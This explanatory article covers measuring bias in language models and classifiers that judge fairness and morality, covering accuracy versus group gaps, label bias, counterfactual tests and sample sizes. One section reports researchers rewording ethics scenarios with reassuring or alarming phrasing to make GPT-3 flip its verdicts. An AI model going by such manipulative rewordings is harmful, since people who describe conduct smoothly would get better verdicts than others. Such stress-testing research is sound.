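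Some of the differences didn't follow familiar prejudices. Gemma 2 gave women born in Middle Eastern or African cities an average of 2.4 months, compared with 4.5 months for women born in Warsaw. Mixtral gave defendants with law degrees 5.3 months and those with a technical secondary education 8.0 months, but their jobs and wages also differed, so education may not be the cause.

### Using a biased model to study courts

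A model that has learned a court's prejudices might be useful for research, even though it would be a bad judge. Chalkidis and colleagues argue that legal language technology can help sociologists expose biases in the justice system and examine how courts make decisions. For example, researchers can run a model in seconds on two versions of the same case, one with a male defendant and one with a female defendant, which they can't do with a real court.

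A model's bias is hard to trace to its source. The models in *LLMs on Trial* reproduced some known patterns in Chinese sentencing, but some of them also responded to the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention. That bias more likely came from the models' general training than from the courts. A researcher could not have told the two kinds of bias apart without already knowing the real sentencing patterns.

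Fine-tuning a model on one court's rulings brings its judgments closer to that court's, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in pre-training. The model would also learn the judges' accounts of the facts, and its fine-tuning data would omit disputes that never reached them. If the model gave longer sentences to defendants with rural registration, researchers would have good reason to compare the actual sentences of rural and urban defendants convicted of similar crimes. They would need that comparison before concluding that the court was biased.

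## Why high accuracy does not show that bias is gone

A classifier with 90% accuracy matches the reference labels in 90% of test cases, but it can still be biased. Errors in cases involving a small group may barely lower the overall score, and accuracy does not distinguish errors that favor a group from errors that harm it. If the labels are biased, a model can also score well by copying that bias.

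### A small group barely affects the total

Aggregate accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their size. If a small group has a share $s$ of the cases, then

$$A = (1-s)\,a_{\text{rest}} + s\,a_{\text{small}}$$

Suppose 95% of complaints come from native speakers, and the classifier gets 92% of these right. The other 5% come from people writing in a second language, and it gets 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 90.4%, even though it errs five times as often on complaints from second-language writers.

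The classifier could do much worse on the small group and still have the same overall accuracy. At 90.4%, it is wrong on 9.6% of all cases, which is more cases than the small group contains. It could therefore misjudge every second-language complaint and still reach 90.4% by judging 95.2% of the others correctly.

Averaging also affects which version of a model developers choose. Improving accuracy by one point for native speakers raises overall accuracy by 0.95 points. Accuracy for the small group would have to improve by 19 points to have the same effect. A team that picks the version with the highest overall accuracy will therefore tend to favour improvements for native speakers, which widen the gap.

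### Opposite errors can cancel out

Reporting accuracy separately for each group would expose that problem but can miss another. Suppose a classifier judges claims about what people deserve, and half of each group's claims are fair.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fair claims that it calls "fair" | 90% | 60% |
| Unfair claims that it calls "fair" | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Verdict rate ("fair") | 65% | 35% |

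The classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but it accepts group A's unfair claims four times as often and rejects group B's fair claims four times as often. If $T$ is the share of fair claims that it calls "fair" and $F$ is the share of unfair claims that it calls "fair", then with balanced labels

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+T-F}{2} \qquad \text{verdict rate} = \frac{T+F}{2}$$

Accuracy depends on the difference between $T$ and $F$, while the verdict rate depends on their sum. If a model becomes more likely to judge a group's claims fair, by the same amount for fair and unfair claims, the verdict rate rises and accuracy stays the same.

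Two models can also have similar scores and opposite faults. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and tested how well models detected sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra, a prompted model, had a macro-F1 fairly close to those of fine-tuned Arabic models. But it wrongly flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while the fine-tuned models missed implicit sexism and sexist rules for how women should behave. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism reduced the false alarms but didn't end them. A platform that compared these models only by macro-F1 would miss that GPT-5.6 Terra would remove more harmless religious comments and the fine-tuned models would leave up more sexist ones.

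### A model can score 100% by copying a bias

Now suppose that one group supplies 30% of the cases and that half of its cases are truly fair. The people who made the reference labels systematically marked 20% of those fair cases "unfair", and they made no other mistakes. The share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is

$$0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.03$$

If bias has made 3% of the test labels wrong, a model that copies the bias scores 100%, while a model that judges every case correctly scores 97%. Developers who choose between them by accuracy will choose the biased one.

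The correct model looks even worse when scores are broken down by group. It scores 90% for the mistreated group and 100% for everyone else, so it fails a test of equal accuracy across groups, which the biased model passes. The rate of "fair" verdicts is more informative, because the biased model calls only 40% of the mistreated group's cases "fair" when the true figure is 50%, but researchers seldom know the true figure.

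More reliable labels would settle the question, but *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) points out that these "gold standard" labels are scarce, so bias in human decisions can rarely be measured, and that the expert panels who supply them in healthcare are costly. In this example, a fairly small sample would be enough. If a panel judged 100 of the group's cases correctly, it would disagree with about ten of the labels, compared with none for other people's cases. On a disputed question of fairness, though, people could also challenge the panel's judgements.

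### The pronoun and gender experiment

In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the accuracy of real models did not track their verdict rates. The researchers rewrote each of 550 ETHICS sentences, half of them labelled "fair", in 26 ways, which made 14,850 sentences including the originals. In some versions only the person changed, so "I deserve a big raise because I bring in lots of clients" became a sentence about "you", "she", "they" or Ethan. Others added "as a man", "as a woman", "as a non-binary person" or a phrase describing a mixed group. A language model drafted the basic changes of person, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. All 27 versions of a sentence kept its original label.

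The researchers told the nine prompted models to answer without explanation and set their randomness to zero, so that a change in a model's answer would more likely come from the wording than from chance.

Grok 4 Fast Reasoning was the most accurate model, at 76.0% overall. It scored 76.6% on sentences about women, 74.6% on those about men and 73.7% on those about non-binary people. The largest difference was 2.9 points, so someone who checked only accuracy might conclude that gender hardly mattered.

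The verdict rates differed much more, but the published figures contain errors. The researchers define the gap between two versions as

$$\text{SPD}(1 \to 2) = P(\text{fair} \mid \text{version 2}) - P(\text{fair} \mid \text{version 1})$$

The paper states that a positive value favours version 1, but its formula makes a positive value favour version 2. Its written conclusions match the formula.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear which model the numbers describe. For Grok 4, the paper reports gaps of 29.5 points between non-binary people and men, 19.0 between non-binary people and women, and 9.3 between women and men, with the first group in each pair called "fair" more often. These figures are inconsistent, because if the first two are right, the third should be 10.5. The paper also reports exactly 29.5 and 19.0 for a different model, LLaMA 3.1 8B.

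Judging by the *p*-values, the two figures seem to belong to LLaMA. Each gender marker appears to cover about 3,300 sentences, so a 19-point gap would have a *p*-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. LLaMA's reported value, below 10⁻⁶⁷, is consistent with that. Grok 4's is only below 10⁻¹⁴, which would fit a gap of 8 to 10 points. Grok 4 therefore probably favoured women over men by about 9 points, and non-binary people over women by about the same amount. Each gap is still several times the difference in accuracy.

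The 9.3-point gap between women and men is the least doubtful of Grok 4's gender figures, and the formulas for balanced labels show why it barely affected accuracy. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher for women, so $T$ must have been about 11 points higher and $F$ about 7 points higher. Grok 4 was therefore more likely to accept a sentence about a woman than one about a man, whether the label was "fair" or "unfair". The extra mistakes on unfair sentences cancelled out most of the extra correct answers on fair ones.

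The next table compares three of the other models. The gaps between women and men for GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA are differences between published gaps.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, non-binary people over men | Gap, women over men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 68.7% | 9.8 points | 4.6 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 29.5 points | 10.5 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 1.5B | 52.7% | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |

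A model's accuracy did not predict the size of its gap between non-binary people and men. GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA were almost equally accurate, but LLaMA's gap was three times as large. The small DeepSeek model had the smallest gap and was barely better than guessing. This conclusion holds whether or not the 29.5-point gap belongs to Grok 4. If it does, the most accurate model had the largest known gap of this kind.

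Pronouns also affected the verdicts. Most models called third-person sentences "fair" most often and second-person sentences least often. Grok 4 called third-person sentences "fair" about 12 percentage points more often than second-person ones, and the difference for LLaMA 3.2 3B was 36.3 points. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that "you" appears in training data mostly in commands, warnings and confrontations, but they did not test this explanation.

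They also report how often each sentence's 27 verdicts differed from its label, calling these differences "flips". The term is misleading for sentences on which a model's verdict rarely changes. For example, one sentence says that the speaker is justified in wanting a swimming pool in their room when staying in a penthouse suite. GPT-4o Mini's verdict differed from the label "unfair" in 26 of the 27 versions, so it was nearly always the same, and many people might also dispute that label. A model's verdict is far more sensitive to wording on a sentence where it differs from the label half the time.

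A model can have the same accuracy on two versions of a dataset even if many of its verdicts change. The fine-tuned model *just-bert-base* scored 74.6% on the original justice sentences and 74.6% after its makers rewrote them from another grammatical perspective. It may have given the same verdicts both times, but it could also have changed its verdict on up to 51% of the sentences without affecting its accuracy. This is because when a verdict changes and the label doesn't, one of the two answers must be wrong, and the model was wrong on 25.4% of each set.

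### Does "a non-binary person" change only the gender?

A counterfactual test is supposed to change only one feature of a text, but these versions probably changed more. In the third person, "he" and "she" indicate gender with a single ordinary word. The non-binary version begins "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", which adds a phrase, sounds unnatural and draws attention to identity. A model might respond to any of these changes.

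The first-person versions are better matched, because "as a man", "as a woman" and "as a non-binary person" have the same form, but their implications still differ. Someone who says "I, as a man, deserve a raise" could seem to be claiming the raise because he is a man. With "as a non-binary person", the sentence is easier to read as a complaint that an employer has overlooked the speaker. Both speakers give hard work as their reason, but a reader could sensibly infer different disputes.

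Fernandes and colleagues think texts on non-binary topics often discuss equality and social justice, so models come to associate the two. If so, a model could be responding to the subject of discrimination and might react similarly to "as a wheelchair user". Researchers could check by adding an identity with no such associations, such as "as a left-handed person", or by giving the person's gender in a separate sentence beforehand.

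This objection weakens the evidence that wording affects verdicts less than it weakens the claim that models favour non-binary people. An employer who screens complaints with a classifier would have a problem either way, since the reason for the raise has not changed. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) also suggests that gender matters without an added phrase. It used the paired GenMO stories and found that changing only the main character's gender could produce opposite moral opinions. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old.

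It is less clear whether the models learned this pattern from ordinary people's verdicts. In *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales studied real online judgements of people who had disclosed their gender and found no gender bias. Their material differs too much from the ETHICS sentences for a direct comparison, but their finding is a reason not to assume that the gaps simply reflect public opinion.

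### Scores that count every annotator

A model can match every majority label and still disagree with many of the annotators. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to score models against each annotator's own opinion instead.

They first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness. Their target is an annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the same text many times. If a person departs from their primary label with probability $p$, two of their answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability

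$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

Gordon and colleagues could measure $r$ for a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, because annotators had sometimes seen the same comment twice. On comments where 55% to 60% of annotators chose the majority label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes $p$ about 0.18. The researchers then adjust the votes:

$$\text{adjusted share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - p}{1-2p}$$

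If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the split after adjusting for inconsistent labeling is about 65% to 35%, so most of the disagreement remains. The method then compares the model's verdict with labels drawn in those proportions.

One toxicity classifier was based on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. When tested the usual way, against majority labels, it had a 97.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a harmless one. Against individual opinions, that figure fell to 72.6%, and recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, fell from 82.7% to 49.9%. A better model could hardly have helped, because even one that matched every majority label would have scored only 73.4%, with a recall of 49.4%.

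How much the adjustment lowers accuracy depends on the task. For a model that always matched the majority, adjusted accuracy was 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles, 79.5% for rating adult content, and 99.7% for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The adjustment is approximate. In a test on people who had judged the same comment at least three times, it moved accuracy only 27.4% of the way from the unadjusted figure to the correct one.

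A low adjusted score is not itself evidence of bias against a group, because it does not show who disagrees with the model. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 60% of texts and split 65% to 35% on the rest. A model that always sides with the majority agrees with 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.65, or 86%, of their judgements, so its adjusted score is 86% whoever is in the minority. If the minority is a different 35% of annotators each time, everyone agrees with the model on about 86% of texts. If it is always the same people, they agree with the model on only 60% of texts, while everyone else agrees with it on all of them.

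Newer studies have mostly compared classifiers' scores on texts that annotators agreed about with their scores on texts that annotators disputed. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) fine-tuned BERT to sort posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The model was 69% accurate overall, with 80% accuracy on posts where all three annotators agreed and 58% on the others. A version that modelled annotators separately was the best on agreed posts, at 83%, and the worst on disputed ones, at 55%. The ordinary model was also overconfident. When it misclassified posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the version that modelled annotators separately.

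Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't fix the problem and that researchers should collect labels differently, for example on a graded scale of harm. But part of the drop comes from disagreement among human judges. Suppose two-thirds of people would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. A new panel of three would choose "hateful" by majority vote only 74% of the time, so even human judges would often disagree with the reference label on such posts. The lower score is a reason for caution about disputed cases, but it makes the model look worse at handling them than it is.

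Bazaid and Zubiaga likewise found that fine-tuned models and GPT-5.6 Terra made more errors on disputed comments. Training on the full spread of labels brought the fine-tuned models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and left macro-F1 about the same. The dataset may also have a bias that neither macro-F1 nor closeness to the annotators would reveal. Two men and one woman labelled the comments in each dialect, so the men outvoted the woman whenever they agreed and she did not.

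### Above-human scores and reworded scenarios

Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, prompted GPT-3 with labelled examples that shared words with each new scenario. The model reached 94.5% accuracy on the short commonsense stories in ETHICS, compared with 93.7% for Mechanical Turk workers.

The model predicted the reference label more accurately than the workers did, but this does not mean it judged the scenarios better. The researchers had asked the workers to explain their answers. In 44% of the cases where a worker disagreed with the label, the worker had made a different assumption about the situation. One, for instance, thought it wrong to toss a mother's book onto a bed because people should treat others' belongings with respect. Cultural differences explained another 12% of the disagreements,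 and pressing the wrong button explained 11%. Of the model's errors, 59% were on scenarios where no worker had disagreed with the label, including one where it classified packing a dog into a suitcase with clothes and gifts as acceptable.

Albrecht and colleagues then reworded scenarios to make the model fail. Helpful-sounding language often led the model to label bad acts acceptable. For example, it correctly labeled it wrong to ignore friends' warnings and drive home drunk, but it changed its label when the researchers added that the person drove "extremely slowly and carefully". All ten people who rated the new version still thought it was wrong. Alarming words had the opposite effect. The model labeled pouring hot coffee into a cup acceptable, but labeled it wrong when the speaker "dumped the burning hot coffee" instead.

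Some of the rewordings changed more than the style. When "I adopted a cat from the animal shelter" became "I wanted the cat, so I took it", only two of ten people still found it acceptable, so the model's new verdict was sensible. But for 20 of the 30 published rewordings meant to cause errors, at least eight of ten people agreed with the original label. The researchers chose these examples because they worked, so they show that the weakness existed, but not how often it would affect ordinary users.

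This weakness could easily become a bias between groups. If a model responds to reassuring language, people who present their conduct well will get better verdicts than people who describe the same conduct bluntly or in a second language. A test set written in one plain style would contain few such cases, so it could not reveal the difference.

In a later update, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues reported that a newer model, GPT-4, got most of the reworded scenarios right. It still failed on one in which the speaker moves a pen an inch to the right of the bridge of someone's nose, where the eye is. They could not say whether GPT-4 reasoned better about ethics or had simply been trained differently. BlueDot Impact's *Some issues in predictive ethics modeling* describes a similar weakness in another ethics classifier, whose accuracy fell to 77% when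 the wording implied that a situation already deserved a certain label.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4 but no longer current. The models and members of the public analysed moral scenarios, and other people compared their answers without being asked for a single correct verdict. Every model did at least as well as the public on 12 published scenarios. But three were significantly worse than the public at identifying the morally important facts in 12 new scenarios, where those facts were scattered among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit, and its answers would be judged better than the human ones in about 41% of comparisons.

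This supports the suspicion that tidy test scenarios make models look better than they are. However, the models were not significantly worse at reaching clear conclusions, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of several for each scenario but used each model's first attempt.

One of the same researchers has since argued for a more favourable view in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). The study used a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good answer should cover. Three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, covered 68% to 72% of these points in free-form answers. When asked to write such a list themselves, the models covered 84% to 89%. They also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

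Zhu and Lazar's results are good evidence that the earlier scores underestimated what models know about moral questions, but much weaker evidence that the models' verdicts are unbiased. LLaMA 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points, yet its rate of "fair" verdicts rose by 36.3 percentage points when Fernandes and colleagues changed "you" to the third person. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86% and had the 29.5-point gap between non-binary people and men. Zhu and Lazar distinguish between knowing the relevant considerations and organising them into a sound answer. They also cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

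### Are better models fairer?

GPT-4's improvement on the reworded scenarios gives some reason to think it is also less biased. Bias causes errors, so a model that makes fewer errors should usually be less biased. A better model may also understand the reasons in a text well enough to rely less on superficial cues such as pronouns.

If the reference labels are right, high enough accuracy does guarantee small gaps. Each error can move a group's verdict rate away from its true rate by only one case. For two groups with the same share of fair cases and error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$,

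$$|\text{verdict rate}_A - \text{verdict rate}_B| \le e_A + e_B$$

The same limit applies to flips in a counterfactual test, as in the example of *just-bert-base*. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the cases, its error rate can be at most the total error rate divided by $s$. The table shows how close to perfect a classifier must be before these limits are useful. The middle column assumes that both groups have the accuracy shown, and the last column treats it as the accuracy over all cases.

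| Accuracy | Largest possible gap in verdict rates | Lowest possible accuracy for a group with 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 points | 0% |
| 90% | 20 points | 0% |
| 99% | 2 points | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 points | 98% |

Most of the fairness classifiers that researchers have tested score between about 50% and 90%, a range in which large gaps between groups are still possible. An improvement within that range may shrink a gap or widen it, depending on which errors disappear. Suppose the classifier with opposite errors learns to accept all of group A's fair claims, instead of 90% of them, and nothing else changes. Its accuracy for group A rises from 75% to 80%, and nobody gets a worse verdict. But its verdict rate for group A also rises, from 65% to 70%, so the gap with group B grows from 30 points to 35.

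The available results are mixed. In FairLex, the stronger model had smaller differences between groups for nine of ten attributes but a larger one for defendant states. In the pronoun experiment, the least accurate model had the smallest gap between non-binary people and men, probably because a model that is close to guessing responds weakly to everything in a sentence, including gender. A developer can reasonably expect a better model to often be fairer, and might start with the more accurate of two untested models, but this expectation can't replace measuring the gaps.

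The guarantee also holds only if the labels are correct. In the earlier example, 3% of the labels were wrong, all to the disadvantage of one group. A model that matches 99% of those labels differs from them in only 1% of cases, so it must repeat at least two-thirds of the mistakes. The further a model's accuracy rises above 97%, the more of these mistakes it must repeat.

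## Testing by group and by context

A good accuracy score can hide large gaps between groups, so developers have to measure those gaps directly. Suppose a housing tribunal wants to use a classifier to label the landlord's conduct in each tenant's complaint "fair" or "unfair", so that staff can start with the "unfair" ones. The tribunal needs to know whether the classifier makes more mistakes on complaints from some groups of tenants than from others, and whether it still works on complaints from another website, city or country.

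### Choosing the harm, the groups and the labels

The plan should start with the harm each error causes, because that determines which error to count. A tenant might wait months for heating if the classifier labels a valid complaint "fair", whereas a clerk loses an hour if it labels an unfounded complaint "unfair". The main figure is therefore the false negative rate, the share of valid complaints that the classifier misses. The tribunal should also report each group's verdict rate, which does not depend on the reference labels.

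Some of the groups to test come from discrimination law, such as those defined by ethnic origin, sex, disability and age. Others matter because the classifier receives only text, and tenants who write in a second language, dictate into a phone or have a lawyer's help may describe the same leak very differently. The tribunal should choose the groups before it sees any results, so that nobody can pick the ones that make the classifier look good.

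A panel of housing lawyers who judge a fresh sample of complaints without seeing the classifier's verdicts is a better source of labels than past rulings. Past rulings would be easier to get, but they would carry over the tribunal's own habits. Tenants from the affected groups should label the same complaints, since they may notice harms that lawyers overlook, such as the effect of a broken lift on a fifth-floor tenant with a heart condition. The tenants' labels don't settle what the law says, but the panel should look again at any complaint that most tenants call unfair and the lawyers call fair.

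A random sample would contain few complaints from small groups. The tribunal should instead draw a set number from each group, then weight the groups by their real size when it calculates overall accuracy.

### How many cases each group needs

If the classifier gets a share $a$ of a group's $n$ cases right, the 95% interval around that figure is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a classifier is 80% accurate on 50 cases from one group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. If it is 90% accurate on 50 cases from a second group, the interval for the difference runs from 4 points in the first group's favour to 24 points in the second's. The test therefore can't rule out either equal accuracy or a very large gap, and a tribunal that reported only "no significant difference" would leave out that uncertainty.

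The number of cases needed per group to detect a gap between accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the common standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

| Accuracy of the two groups | Cases per group | Cases for 30 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 27,000 |
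| 80% and 70% | 290 | 8,700 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 2,400 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. The same formula works for error rates, but each rate uses only some of the complaints. A false negative rate uses only valid complaints, so if 40% of a group's complaints are valid, the tribunal needs 2,250 complaints to get 900 valid ones.

The classifier's confidence is also worth reporting for each group. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (*Are you sure?*, 2025) tested 11 models for content moderation and found that some matched the labels of annotators from minority groups accurately but with low confidence. If the tribunal sent uncertain cases to a slower manual queue, one group could wait longer even though the classifier was equally accurate for all groups.

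### Counterfactual pairs

The tribunal can also test pairs of complaints that differ only in the tenant's identity. Pairs need fewer cases because the two versions have everything else in common. If a tester compares men's complaints with women's, one sample may happen to contain more clear-cut cases, and it takes a large sample to average out such differences. In a pair, an easy complaint is easy in both versions. The number of pairs needed is about

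$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\text{share of pairs with two different verdicts}}{(\text{gap in verdict rates})^2}$$

Suppose changing the tenant from a man to a woman changes the verdict from "unfair" to "fair" in 7% of complaints and from "fair" to "unfair" in 2%. The tribunal would need about 280 pairs of complaints to detect this 5-point gap. With separate samples of men and women, detecting a gap between verdict rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 complaints from each group. The pairs also need no reference labels, so the lawyers don't have to spend time labeling them.

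The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the pairs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that sentence templates give testers precise control but lack the variety of natural language. Editing real complaints is a reasonable compromise. The tribunal should leave out complaints in which identity affects the tenant's legal rights, such as a wheelchair user's request for a ramp, and test those separately against the correct answer for each version.

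Two controls help interpret the other comparisons. Running the same complaint twice shows how often the verdict changes by chance. Adding an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the tenant's favourite sport, shows whether any added phrase affects the verdict, a possibility that weakened the pronoun and gender experiment. Toolkits such as JustEva can automate the comparisons.

Pairs can't replace the comparison of real complaints, because they would miss indirect discrimination, such as the rejection of complaints in imperfect English.

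### Combinations of attributes

A classifier can pass a separate test for each attribute and still perform badly for people with a particular combination of attributes. The table shows the share of valid complaints that a hypothetical classifier misses, with equal numbers of tenants in the four combined groups.

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
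| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A classifier can have the same error rate for men and women, and for first- and second-language writers, yet miss three times as many valid complaints from women writing in their first language as from men writing in theirs. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result.

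The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30, and checking all of them for a 5-point gap takes the 27,000 cases in the earlier table. But if the tribunal runs 30 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 79% chance that at least one will show a significant gap where none exists. Dividing the threshold by 30 lowers that chance to about 5% but doubles the number of cases needed, to about 55,000.

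Few tribunals could collect so many complaints, but detecting a large gap takes far fewer. The difference between 10% and 30% in the table takes about 60 valid complaints per group to detect, or 1,800 for 30 groups. A sensible compromise is to test single attributes for small gaps and combinations of attributes for large ones. If a combination appears to have a large gap, the tribunal should check it on new complaints, because chance usually makes the worst of 30 results look worse than it is.

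### Asking who is likely to be chosen and who should be

A result for one group may also depend on whether the testers ask for a prediction or a judgement. A model that has learned about discrimination could reasonably predict a worse outcome for a minority tenant, but it should not recommend one.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested this distinction on six prompted models using 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications. One is white and usually a man. The other, such as a Black working-class woman, has a combination of attributes linked to documented disadvantage. Each model answered twice, once to say who was likely to do better and once to decide what should happen. Another model classified the answers as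 equal or as favouring one person, and it agreed with a human checker 98.8% of the time.

The researchers score a model by taking its share of equal answers to the decision question and subtracting its share of equal answers to the prediction question. A high score means that the model treats people equally when it decides but predicts unequal outcomes.

| Model | Housing: equal when deciding | Housing: equal when predicting | Average difference, all six areas |
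|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 7% | +55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 12% | +52 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6% | 18% | +43 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 8% | +42 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 73% | +6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 89% | −14 points |

A low score doesn't necessarily mean discrimination. GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to most prediction questions, which could be reasonable caution. The score also doesn't measure whether a prediction is accurate.

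The low figures for housing decisions come partly from the instructions. The housing and hiring prompts required the model to select one candidate, so it could give an equal answer only by ignoring that instruction. In criminal justice and customer service, where it could give both people the same outcome, all six models did so at least 98% of the time. Some of the published intervals for these results run from 100% to 100%, which is too optimistic, because a sample of about 100 scenarios with no unequal answers is compatible with a true rate of unequal answers of about 3%.

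The forced choices also revealed a serious trap for testers. In the main test, the white candidate always came first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a choice in the hiring scenarios, it picked that candidate about 84% of the time, which looks like strong racial bias. When the researchers reversed the order, it picked the minority candidate roughly 95% of the time. They score direction from +1, if every choice favours the white candidate, to −1, if every choice favours the other. Sonnet's score was 0.68 in the original order and −0.91 in the reverse order. Two simple averages separate the effects:

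$$\text{effect of identity} = \frac{0.68 + (-0.91)}{2} \approx -0.11 \qquad \text{effect of order} = \frac{0.68 - (-0.91)}{2} \approx 0.80$$

All six models favoured the first candidate in forced choices. Sonnet mostly chose whoever came first, with a slight preference for the minority candidate. After averaging over both orders, all six leaned towards the minority candidate in hiring, by between 0.11 and 0.58. A test with one fixed order would have shown the wrong direction of bias for some of them. The tribunal's classifier avoids this problem because it reads one complaint at a time, but a version that ranked two complaints by urgency would need testing in both orders.

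Small changes in wording also affected scores. In a simplified prompt, removing the word "likely" from the prediction question cut GPT-OSS 120B's average score from 51 points to 6. This trial had only 20 scenarios per area, but the drop is too large to ignore. The tribunal should therefore run its tests with the exact prompt it plans to use, and repeat them whenever someone edits the prompt.

A model wrote all the benchmark's scenarios, so they may be tidier than real cases. Most pairs also differ in several attributes at once, so the results can't show whether race, gender or class caused a difference.

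### Moving to new sources and jurisdictions

The tribunal might train its classifier on complaints from an online form and later use it on emails. The experiment by Naranbat and colleagues on Twitter and Reddit posts shows how badly a classifier can perform after such a change, and how an overall score can hide the problem. The table gives the share of Reddit posts with each label that their smaller fine-tuned model, DistilBERT, identified correctly.

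| Label | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 46% | 5% |
| Care | 53% | 4% |
| Loyalty | 34% | 3% |
| Authority | 34% | 1% |
| No moral theme | 80% | 98% |

The model trained on Twitter missed almost every moral theme in the Reddit posts. Because most of the posts have no moral theme, it still got all the labels right for 64.3% of them, compared with 64.5% for the model trained on Reddit.

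The two collections defined fairness differently. The Reddit collection's annotators used separate labels for equality and proportionality, which the researchers merged into "fairness". The merging may explain part of the drop for fairness, but it can't explain the similar drop for care, which needed no merging.

Naranbat and colleagues propose a new measure of consistency between platforms, but it can be as misleading as the overall score. For each theme, it is 1 minus the gap in verdict rates, so the perfect correlation they report between the two follows from the definition. Loyalty gets the best consistency score, about 0.96, even though the Twitter-trained model found only 3% of Reddit posts about loyalty. The theme is rare, so even a model that never detects it will have a verdict rate close to that of a model that does. The measure also compares a Reddit-trained model on Twitter with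 a Twitter-trained model on Reddit, which mixes differences between models with differences between platforms. A cleaner test would run one model on both platforms and report the share of posts on each theme that it finds.

The tribunal should do the same, keeping all complaints from at least one source out of training and using them only for testing. It should then report the false negative rate for each group within each source, since a classifier could judge second-language writers' complaints well on a structured form but poorly in free-form emails.

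Testing in a new jurisdiction is harder because the right answer may change. One country might allow a landlord to end a tenancy without giving a reason, while its neighbour forbids this. Lawyers in the new jurisdiction would have to relabel the complaints. The tribunal could also give the classifier versions of the same complaint that differ only in the stated location, and check that the verdict changes only where the law differs.

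### Letting experts review disagreements

When a classifier does badly in a new setting, the labels may be at fault. In *Automate or Assist?*, Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues examined this using the transcripts of eight US death penalty trials of women, each more than 1,100 pages long. Assistants with legal training had spent over 300 hours marking gender-biased language on four themes, such as describing the defendant as a bad mother. The researchers fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT on seven trials and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each trial in turn.

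The model did poorly when measured against the assistants' labels. Only 15% of the passages it flagged for the theme of emotions contained a sentence the assistants had marked. The researchers then gave 116 passages on which the model and the assistants disagreed to three lawyers with experience of capital cases. The lawyers did not know which labels came from the model and which from the assistants.

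| Theme | Sided with the model | Sided with the assistants | Could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate emotions | 16 | 11 | 1 |
| Hypersexualisation | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Greed, deceit or evil | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Bad mother | 3 | 18 | 5 |

The lawyers decided that 16 of the 22 passages the assistants had left unmarked for emotions did belong to that theme, so some of the model's apparent mistakes were labeling errors. The assistants had often missed remarks about a lack of remorse, and the lawyers added a category for these. For the two themes where the model did worst, the lawyers often found that it had flagged neutral facts or text unrelated to the theme. It could not distinguish a statement that a woman was on trial for killing her child from a remark implying that a good mother would have behaved differently.

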